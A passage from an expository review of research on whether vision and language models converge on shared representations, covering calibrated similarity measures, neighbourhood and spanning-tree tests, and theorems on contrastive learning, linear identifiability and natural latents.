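For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. If the two networks are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds 0 at most 5% of the time. Repeating the search for the best layers within each shuffle is important because, in the simulation, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave deeper models an advantage.

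Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two networks' representations but leaves the representations themselves unchanged. It therefore corrects for width and depth, but not for any real connection between an image and its caption. A positive calibrated score shows that two sets of representations are related, but not that training caused the relationship.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, using 204 model pairs and the same 1,024 captioned images. They correlated each similarity score with the language models' ranking by capability. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for mKNN. For Procrustes similarity, which they computed for a smaller set of models, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

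All 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN after calibration, so calibration didn't show that the overall geometry of vision and language models is unrelated. It showed that width and depth could account for most of the apparent increase in overall similarity with capability. This barely weakens Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which was mKNN, but it casts more doubt on their conclusion that networks are approaching a shared model of reality.

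Gröger and colleagues instead proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it but is not implied by it.

### How local is a neighbourhood?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such neighbourhoods are hardly local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs make up the nearest 1%, but in a set this sparse, even an image's nearest neighbour may not resemble it much. Two networks could match an image to the same neighbour simply because the set contains nothing more similar.

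To test this, they kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set from which each query's nearest neighbours are drawn. One gallery held a million pairs from Wikipedia, and another held 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

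For example, given a photograph of a car, both networks may pick the only other car in a small gallery. In a large gallery, the vision network can pick a car in the same pose while the language network picks a caption that names the same model of car, so the choices differ even though both are sensible. Most of the matches that remained in the large galleries were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter had missed.

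A score of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times what chance would give with 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues replied that chance is the wrong standard for a claim of convergence, because two identical representations would agree however many candidates there were. This seems right, since the hypothesis is that networks are approaching the same representation, and beating chance shows only that two networks have something in common.

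Large galleries also don't always produce low scores. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged galleries. The comparison favours these pairs, though, because both models receive exactly the same input.

When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% of the gallery as neighbours, similarity between vision and language models stayed stable as the gallery grew. Stronger language models were more similar to DINOv2 when the measure used ten neighbours out of 1,024. This trend disappeared at ten neighbours out of a million but returned at 10,000 out of a million.

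Gröger and colleagues had also varied the number of neighbours within the original 1,024 pairs. Agreement between models rose most clearly with capability at ten neighbours, and the trend was flatter at 100. The two studies suggest that more capable models agree more on the nearest 1% of inputs, where there was room to improve, though the increase is less clear for the nearest 10%. At the nearest 0.001%, agreement no longer rises with capability. If the Aristotelian hypothesis is true, the neighbourhoods that models share are broad, more like pictures of vehicles than pictures of one particular car.

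The original test set pairs each image with one caption, although an image can have many good captions and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues also used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each caption. The mKNN score fell as they added alternatives on one side only, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. The score fell because one side had become more crowded, so they treated the drop as a limitation of mKNN.

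### Recent language models and longer captions

If the original trend holds, language models should become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models. They fitted a line to the models from Huh and colleagues' study and checked whether it predicted how similar newer, stronger models were to the vision model DINOv2.

Whether the trend continued depended on how they measured strength. On four benchmarks of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, similarity levelled off. The trend line predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing their average, with an $R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58. Leaving out models further trained to follow instructions or to reason didn't change this. But on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on the prediction of Wikipedia text, the trend partly continued, with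 an $R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49 respectively. Huh and colleagues had measured strength mainly by text prediction, so their trend has not simply stopped. It seems to follow skill at predicting text more than skill at reasoning.

The vision model may also have limited the similarity. Similarity levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the experiment included no pairings of newer language models with newer vision models.

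Short captions may also limit similarity, and Huh and colleagues had already found that longer descriptions raised it. Koepke and colleagues extended this test to captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, using the similarity between pairs of vision models as a ceiling. Similarity rose with caption length at first, then stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, the similarity between vision and language models had reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling in CKA but only 51% to 58% in RSA, which compares the order of all the distances.

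CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which representations vary most. In these models, three directions carried 80% of the weight. RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with the full representations. The remaining directions weren't noise, because adding them kept raising each model's agreement with its own full representation.

Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently, which only partly fits their results. Among images of a single ImageNet class, where only fine distinctions remain, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, a larger share than for the whole collection. Some of the disagreement must therefore concern how images of different classes relate to each other. The 500 words may also still omit details that vision models use, but this is less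 likely to be the full explanation because the gains ended early.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem with the Aristotelian hypothesis. The hypothesis rests on a contrast between mKNN and CKA, but these measures differ in two ways. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The trend in CKA might therefore have weakened because networks disagree about exact distances rather than global structure.

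Separating the two requires a measure that is global but ignores distances. You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs together with the smallest total length. To build it, go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest, and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. A tree over $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links. The similarity score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common:

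$$S_{\text{tree}}(X, Y) = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

In the earlier six-input example, network A places the inputs at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and network B places them at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. A's tree links inputs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. B's tree links inputs 1–2, 2–5, 5–6, 6–3 and 3–4. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

After null calibration, each of the same 204 model pairs shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. took this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the new measure ranked the pairs almost exactly as mKNN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968, so it may not have added much.

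They then asked whether the networks also agree on the lengths of the links and the distances between neighbours that they share. Each shared pair of inputs received a weight that falls as the two networks' distances diverge:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the distances in each network divided by that network's 90th-percentile distance, and $\tau$ is the tolerance for mismatches, not the calibration threshold. At a tolerance of 1, the weighted scores were 86% of their original value for neighbours and 83% for trees. At 0.1 they were 39% and 35%, and at 0.01 they were about 6% for both.

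The formula guarantees some decline, so the percentages alone don't show that the distances are very different. If every shared pair differed by 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 would leave about 39% of the score, close to what You and colleagues measured. Mismatches of that size are moderate, but distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar to one another anyway.

The change in the trend with model size is more informative. Larger models agreed more on which inputs are related, but this improvement faded for both neighbours and trees as the tolerance became stricter and the distances also had to match. The same happened with pairs of video and language models.

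This is better evidence about distances than Gröger and colleagues had. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and at its narrowest setting they found no similarity above chance. But that setting may have been too narrow to detect anything. In DINOv2, Koepke and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between an image and its nearest neighbour in the original set. If the vectors have length one, the narrowest setting gives such a pair a kernel value of about two billionths, so the kernel captures almost nothing except each input's similarity to itself.

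### How strict is each test?

The dispute is easier to follow once the tests are in order of strictness, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arranged them. If two networks match exactly on one of these properties, they also match on every property below it:

1. all distances between inputs
2. all distances, up to one overall change of scale (which is enough to make linear CKA equal to 1)
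3. the order of all distances, from shortest to longest
4. each input's ranking of the others by distance
5. each input's list of $k$ nearest neighbours

The spanning tree is on a separate branch from the neighbour lists. The order of all distances determines the tree, but the tree and the neighbour lists don't determine each other. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from the bottom of this list, although the hypothesis, at least in its idealised form, belongs at the top.

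The ordering holds only for exact matches. When a match is partial, a pair can score high on a stricter property and low on a looser one, as in the earlier example with eight inputs, where CKA was above 0.999 and mKNN was 0.

Two networks could also share the order of all distances and still have a low CKA if one stretched long distances more than short ones. Shi and colleagues proved that two different contrastive objectives can have this effect in an idealised model. They looked for it in 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models and found almost none. After allowing for a change of scale and a constant shift, the best order-preserving stretch explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch in the typical pair, so the networks' distances differ in order as well as size.

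A tree must include each input's link to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. In the six-input example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links. For the pretrained models, Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared links. They concluded that tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with one neighbour, which would explain the correlation of 0.968.

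That doesn't entirely refute the claim by You and colleagues. The other links, which connect groups of neighbours to each other, make up only 15% to 16% of each tree and about 12% of the shared links, so networks share them at roughly three-quarters of the rate for nearest-neighbour links. The overlap in these other links was above chance in at least 93% of pairs. Networks therefore seem to share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

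### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues also asked whether the trend that calibration removed from CKA was real. CKA's chance score depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its representations vary substantially. Some layers have a much higher effective dimension than others, and so a higher chance score.

Calibrating the best score over all layers can distort comparisons between models. The real score comes from the layers that match best, but the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance score, and these may be different layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's best score is 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. After calibration, the small model scores 0.33 and the large one 0.27. The large model now ranks lower, possibly because of a layer that had nothing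 to do with its best score.

The table shows how this affected four families of language models. Each trend is the rank correlation between model size and best-layer CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (billions of weights) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
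| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold rose at least as fast as the raw score in the first three families, but more slowly in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

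The reversal for LLaMA-1 doesn't show that larger LLaMA models are less similar to vision models, because the comparison includes only three LLaMA-1 sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The explanation for the reversal also doesn't account for a second result. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88.

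Another difference between the two studies remains unresolved. One version of CKA already uses a formula to remove the chance score, so further calibration should hardly matter. Shi and colleagues found that it changed the trends in this version by 0.06 at most. For a similar version, Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the pooling alone does not obviously explain so large a fall.

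A less prominent result, on the handling of unusually large activations, may matter more than the dispute over calibration. Huh and colleagues capped these activations before rescaling each vector, and the later studies did much the same. With the cap, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 in CKA and 0.84 in mKNN, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Removing the cap therefore reversed even the mKNN trend, which had survived null calibration. Capping is defensible, because a few huge activations could otherwise dominate every distance. This result covers only one model family at one depth, and it would be worth knowing how often such reversals occur elsewhere.

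### Networks that differ only in their seed

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of gallery size, using sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. For pairs of vision and language models, median mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew. Scores were nearly stable when the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the set, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. Shi and colleagues therefore attributed the fall at least partly to the test itself, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger set. This explains why the test becomes stricter as the set grows, but the models still disagree under the stricter test.

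They also ran the test on four pairs of Pythia language models with 410 million weights each. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed. Each doubling of the set would halve a score due purely to chance. It lowered mKNN by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% between the paired Pythia models.

So networks trained the same way can agree about as well on very close neighbours as on distant ones. A flat line doesn't show that their agreement is high, and this one comes from only four pairs of one small model. Still, the contrast fits the idea that fine detail depends on what the runs have in common. The Pythia pairs have the same objective, data, architecture and training procedure, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

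### Where the four studies agree

All four studies found that vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, at least when a neighbourhood covers about 1% of the inputs. None found that these models agree closely on all distances. The studies disagree over whether the shared structure is best called local, coarse or relational, and over whether global similarity grows with scale. Their shared finding is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four start from the same 1,024 captioned images and many of the same models. Still, it suggests that a shared training objective, or any other common cause, would have to explain why vision and language models group inputs into similar broad neighbourhoods, but could leave much of the finer arrangement unexplained.

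## When does an objective determine the representation?

A shared objective can explain why networks group inputs alike only if minimising it largely determines where a network places those inputs. Researchers have proved results of this kind for a few objectives under idealised conditions. Some of the proofs guarantee that two networks place every pair of inputs the same distance apart, while others guarantee much less.

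### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues start with a looser argument, that three pressures push networks towards the same representation. One is the number of tasks, because each task and training example rules out some representations, leaving fewer that can handle them all. Huh and colleagues credit Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins with the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions, which *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024) calls the contravariance principle. Some objectives contain many tasks. To predict the next word of any text on the internet, for example, a language model has to name capital cities, finish sums and match verbs to their subjects.

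The principle is sound, because adding a requirement can never add solutions, but the few that remain may still differ widely. The condition $x^2 > 3$ has infinitely many solutions, while the stricter condition $x^2 = 4$ has only 2 and −2, which are not close together. A hard task might likewise leave a handful of very different representations. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to systems that do many tasks well. A network that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either might do best with shortcuts that reflect nothing about the world beyond its task.

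Another pressure is capacity. If one representation is best for a task, small networks may be unable to produce it and may fall short in different ways, while large networks can all reach it. But a large network can also fit the training data in many more ways, including needlessly complicated ones, so capacity alone could make networks less alike. The argument therefore also depends on the remaining pressure, simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

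A network's capacity and its preference for simple fits are not properties of the objective, since two engineers could use the same loss with networks that differ in both. Only the pressure from many tasks involves the objective, and it depends equally on the data. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a later theory of Cao and Yamins's principle, concerns minimal solutions to hard tasks, so it too combines difficulty with a requirement for simplicity.

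### What a contrastive learner converges to

Huh and colleagues describe pressures that shape representations, and for one family of contrastive objectives they derive the representation itself. They model the world as a sequence of separate events, each of which a camera or a writer can observe. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time (a positive pair) or were drawn independently at random (a negative pair).

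Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of observations $a$ and $b$, let $P(a)$ be the overall frequency of $a$, and let $p$ be the share of training pairs that are positive. The derivation has four steps:

1. The learner gives each pair a score $g(a,b)$. The loss is smallest when this score equals the log odds that the pair is positive:

$$g(a,b) = \log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a,b)}{P(\text{negative} \mid a,b)}$$

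2. Bayes' rule turns these odds into frequencies:

$$g(a,b) = \log \frac{p \, P(a,b)}{(1-p)\, P(a)\, P(b)}$$

3. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits into two parts:

$$g(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

4. The learner computes its score as the inner product of two representations, which is an entry of its kernel. At the minimum of the loss, therefore,

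$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, the first part of the sum in step 3. It is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance, and zero if they are independent. The constant $c$ is the same for every pair. InfoNCE is a more common contrastive loss, in which the learner picks an observation's true partner from a set of candidates. It leads to the same kernel up to a constant and a scale. This constant doesn't depend on $p$, because only differences between the candidates' scores affect the choice.

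Suppose the world has only two events, sun and rain. Two observations close in time are both sun with probability 0.4, both rain with probability 0.4, sun then rain with probability 0.1, and rain then sun with probability 0.1. Each event occurs half the time, so independent draws would give every ordered pair a probability of 0.25. The PMI of sun with itself is $\ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47$, and the PMI of sun with rain is $\ln(0.1/0.25) = -0.92$.

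No two vectors have exactly these inner products. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so both vectors would have a squared length of 0.47, and the inner product of two such vectors can't go below −0.47. Adding the constant $c$ to every entry solves the problem if $0.47 + c$ is at least $0.92 - c$, so $c$ must be at least 0.22. When $c$ is 0.22, the representations of sun and rain can be single numbers, 0.83 and −0.83. By the formula in step 3, $c$ is that large only if at least five in nine of the training pairs are positive. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, $c$ is 0, and no network that scores pairs in this way can reach the ideal scores.

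A larger constant changes the vectors but not the distance between them. With $c = 1$, both have a length of 1.21 and are almost at right angles, whereas at the minimum value of $c$ they point in opposite directions. The squared distance is

$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert^2 = K(a,a) + K(b,b) - 2K(a,b)$$

and the constant cancels. The distance between sun and rain is 1.67 in both cases.

For some worlds, no suitable constant exists. If sun and rain usually alternated, with probability 0.1 for each matching pair and 0.4 for each mixed one, sun would have to be more similar to rain than to itself, and the squared distance between them would be −2.77, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the PMI values of different events are close enough together and each event recurs often enough near itself. They call this condition somewhat strict and suggest that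 networks could converge even if it isn't met exactly.

### From photographs to captions

The derivation extends to different kinds of data if observation is one-to-one, so that each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. The photographs of sun and rain then occur together exactly as often as sun and rain do, and so do the captions. All the probabilities are the same, so the PMI values are too. A contrastive learner trained only on photographs and another trained only on captions would learn the same kernel, apart from the constant, and all their distances would be the same.

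The objective sets the rule that similarity should equal PMI, but the PMI values come from the data. If the probabilities in the two-event world were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the same loss would put sun and rain 0.90 apart instead of 1.67. The result also depends on how close in time the engineer decides two observations must be to form a positive pair.

One-to-one observation is also a very strong assumption. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. When one kind of data leaves something out, they expect the similarity between models' representations to be limited by the information the two kinds share. The low measured similarity between vision and language models is consistent with this limit, but also with other explanations.

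Huh and colleagues checked the derivation on real data using their comparison of colours in photographs with colour words in language models. They laid out the photographs' colours by PMI, computed from pixels no more than four pixels apart. This layout comes directly from the formula, so it doesn't show that vision networks learn PMI. It is also less surprising than it seems, because similar colours were bound to occur together. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light.

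The match with the language models is more interesting because they learned without pixels. One learned contrastively, but the other learned to fill in missing words, an objective the derivation doesn't cover.

### When two languages share only their meaning

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption of one-to-one observation with a more realistic one. They generated artificial languages from a hierarchy of rules. The languages shared rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but had different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and grammar. A sentence and its translation came from the same upper part of the hierarchy.

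The researchers then trained small transformers to predict the next symbol. Two networks, each trained on a different language, represented a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers. The similarity was stronger for languages that shared more levels.

How the best possible predictor works explains this pattern. It works up from the symbols it has received to the hidden upper levels, then back down to the next symbol, so the middle steps deal with what the two languages share. Similarity was never perfect, because a network also has to keep details of its own language to produce the right symbol.

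The objective was the same throughout, so the differences in similarity between pairs of languages came from the data. The objective also did not fully determine how the transformers made their predictions. Their layers matched one of two procedures, depending on the size of the training set and how often sentences mixed the two languages.

### Equal outputs and linear maps

Researchers can say more about the last hidden layer, because classifiers and language models use it in the same way. The layer gives the input $x$ a vector $f(x)$, the network has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, such as a label or the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of $y$ depends on their inner product:

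$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^{\top} g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^{\top} g(y'))}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, then their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. This property is called linear identifiability. The proof is short:

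1. Take two outputs, $A$ and $B$, and divide the probability of $A$ by the probability of $B$. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(A) - g(B))^{\top} f(x)$.
2. If networks 1 and 2 have the same probabilities, they have the same ratio, so $(g_1(A) - g_1(B))^{\top} f_1(x) = (g_2(A) - g_2(B))^{\top} f_2(x)$.
3. Repeat this for $M$ pairs of outputs, where $M$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Put the differences between output vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$. Then $L_1^{\top} f_1(x) = L_2^{\top} f_2(x)$.
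4. If both matrices are invertible, $f_1(x) = (L_1^{\top})^{-1} L_2^{\top} f_2(x)$. The same matrix works for every input.

The simplest case is a layer with one neuron and two outputs, yes and no. If the two output vectors differ by 2 in one network and by 4 in the other, the neuron in the first network must be twice as active as the neuron in the second on every input.

The proof requires enough different outputs to make the matrices invertible, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If the last layer has $M$ neurons, there must be at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 768 neurons in its last layer and about 50,000 possible output tokens, far more than the 769 required. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it if its last layer has more than nine neurons, as is usual.

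Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the claim that an objective determines a representation. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for such networks, is smallest when the outputs match the true probabilities. With unlimited data, perfect training and a network flexible enough to match those probabilities, the objective and the data would together fix the last layer up to a linear map. The random seed and the architecture of the earlier layers would make no difference beyond that map.

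However, a linear map can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose three inputs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second is nearest to the first, but shrinking the vertical axis to a quarter of its length moves the third to (0, 0.5), which is nearer. Two networks could therefore satisfy the theorem exactly and still have a low mKNN. The theorem does guarantee that a linear stitch could join them perfectly and that a linear probe could read the same information from either. It doesn't explain why vision and language models resemble each other, because it applies only to networks with the same inputs and outputs.

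Roeder and colleagues checked how close real training comes to this ideal. In small networks trained contrastively on patches of CIFAR-10 images, representations became closer to linear transformations of each other with more training, data and neurons. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After fitting the best linear maps between models, they found much stronger correlations at the last layer than at three earlier layers. This is consistent with the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks whose last layers differ in width.

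A guarantee that representations match up to rotation and scaling would be stronger, because these changes preserve every point's neighbours. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves this for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Even if two such networks differ in depth and width and train on different views of the same data, they reach the same representation, up to rotation and scaling, at any global minimum of the function that the theorem assumes training minimises. Minimising prediction error alone couldn't guarantee this, because a later layer can undo any stretch of the representation. The result must therefore depend on something else that favours some equally accurate networks over others.

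### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real networks never match each other's output probabilities exactly, so a useful theorem would have to hold when the match is only approximate. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that linear identifiability fails in this case. Two networks can have almost the same output probabilities even though no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

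The reason is that the proof of identifiability uses ratios of probabilities, including very small ones, which barely affect the loss. Suppose two classifiers are shown a photograph of a truck, and both give "truck" a probability of about 0.999. One gives "ship" a probability of one in a thousand and "horse" one in a million, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.007 for this image. But the logarithm of the ratio of ship to horse is 6.9 in one network and −6.9 in the other, and the representations have to reflect that difference.

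Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks on this principle. Both networks placed each input near the vector for its correct label, but they arranged the label vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors from 3 to 18 made both networks assign more probability to the correct labels, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations remained dissimilar, and their average correlation after the best linear maps, which would be 1 for linear copies, never rose above 0.001. So when each training input has a single correct label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to the minimum of the loss and still have dissimilar representations.

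Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their training run. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. Their losses on test images were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations after the best linear maps was 0.55. However, the last layer had only two neurons, which left little room to put every label near all the others that resemble it. The example shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have different representations. It doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between these two networks' outputs was about 1.1.

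They also found a stricter measure of the gap between outputs that does guarantee similar representations when the gap is small enough. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as well. The guarantee applies only when the gap is below $1/(2M)$, which would be about 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2, and the gaps between the CIFAR-10 classifiers were too large.

In a simpler task with artificial data, widening the networks from 16 to 256 neurons per layer made them more similar in both their outputs and their representations. This supports the idea that capacity matters, but it is a result about architecture rather than the training objective. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem, so there is no comparable theorem for most of a network.

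### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes a different approach that doesn't involve layers or losses. It considers two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to what they observe. Each explains the observations with hidden quantities, called latents, and their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's could work out hers.

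Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both can observe, such as two distant regions of a gas in a sealed container. The theorem involves three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation:** Each one's latent accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have to do with each other. Once the latent is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
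- **Redundancy:** Alice's latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

When agreement holds and both reasoners' latents satisfy mediation, Alice's guarantee holds for every latent Bob might use if and only if her own latent also satisfies redundancy. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. The temperature of the gas is at least approximately a natural latent, because it can be measured from either region alone and, once it is known, the details of one region provide almost no information about the other.

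Redundancy is sufficient because it makes Alice's latent part of the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and Bob's latent contains all of that information. It is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each one alone.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The second batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing only the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits. This is a much better kind of robustness than linear identifiability offers.

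But the theorem leaves most of the question open for real networks. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and to be otherwise independent. Even when one exists, Bob needn't represent it. If Bob tracked every molecule in one region of the gas, the temperature would be a function of what he knew, but he might never calculate it. The function could also be very complicated, so the theorem doesn't imply shared neighbours or a linear map.

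Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited room for information should tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest quantity that accounts for the connection between two observations. This is plausible, but it again relies on simplicity and capacity. The objective matters to the theorem only indirectly, as one way of getting two systems to make the same predictions.

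### Two objectives, one order of distances

The studies of pretrained networks found more agreement on broad neighbourhoods than on exact distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain this by assuming that every input has a short list of attributes, such as "striped" or "animal", that is the same for all networks. In their model, a network represents an input as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute, plus noise. The vectors and weights depend on the objective, the architecture and the training procedure.

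If the noise is small and the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on how many attributes they share. Suppose the largest weight is twice the smallest. The contribution of each shared attribute can then vary by up to a factor of four. An input that shares eight attributes with a photograph will always be closer to it than one that shares only one, but it may not be closer than one that shares three. Networks would therefore agree on coarse distinctions but could differ on finer ones.

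This matches the measurements well, but Bangachev and colleagues assume the shared attributes rather than deriving them from any objective. They found some support for the role they give to noise. Representations in language models and text embedding models matched more closely for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if a network needs many examples to represent a word reliably.

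Shi and colleagues derived a similar pattern from the objectives themselves. They compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, which also rewards high inner products between observations that occur together. At its minimum, InfoNCE matches the logarithm of the ratio $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$, as in the derivation of PMI, while the spectral loss matches the ratio itself. Because the logarithm increases with the ratio, the two learners should rank pairs of inputs in the same order but place the inputs at different distances from each other.

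The theorem makes this precise for a world with a finite number of inputs. Each input $x$ has a true representation of length one, and its positive partner is $x'$ with a probability proportional to $P(x')\exp(K(x,x')/t)$, where $K$ is the true kernel and $t$ is a fixed number called the temperature. A balance condition requires these probabilities to have the same normalising constant for every $x$. With enough data, InfoNCE recovers the true squared distances $D$. The spectral loss, after rescaling its vectors to length one, gives

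$$D_{\text{spectral}} = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

This function is increasing, so it preserves the order of the distances, but it compresses long distances more than short ones. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The two learners therefore have the same neighbour lists and spanning trees, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have. Training InfoNCE at a lower temperature is much less disruptive, since it only multiplies all squared distances by the same number.

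Shi and colleagues then computed the minimum of each loss on simulated data and compared 96 pairs of learners at each of eight sample sizes. They counted a pair as agreeing if both learners put all 28 distances among eight test inputs in the same order. No pair agreed with up to $2^{28}$ examples, or about 270 million. With $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, 94 of the 96 agreed. The theory had predicted that 90% would agree at about 14 billion.

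Even with about a trillion examples, the two learners still disagreed about the sizes of distances. When each learner's squared distances were divided by their average, the largest difference between the learners was typically 0.348, the limit that the theorem gives. So even in a world simple enough to solve exactly, two reasonable contrastive objectives lead to different geometries, and the learners need an enormous amount of data to agree on the complete order of distances.

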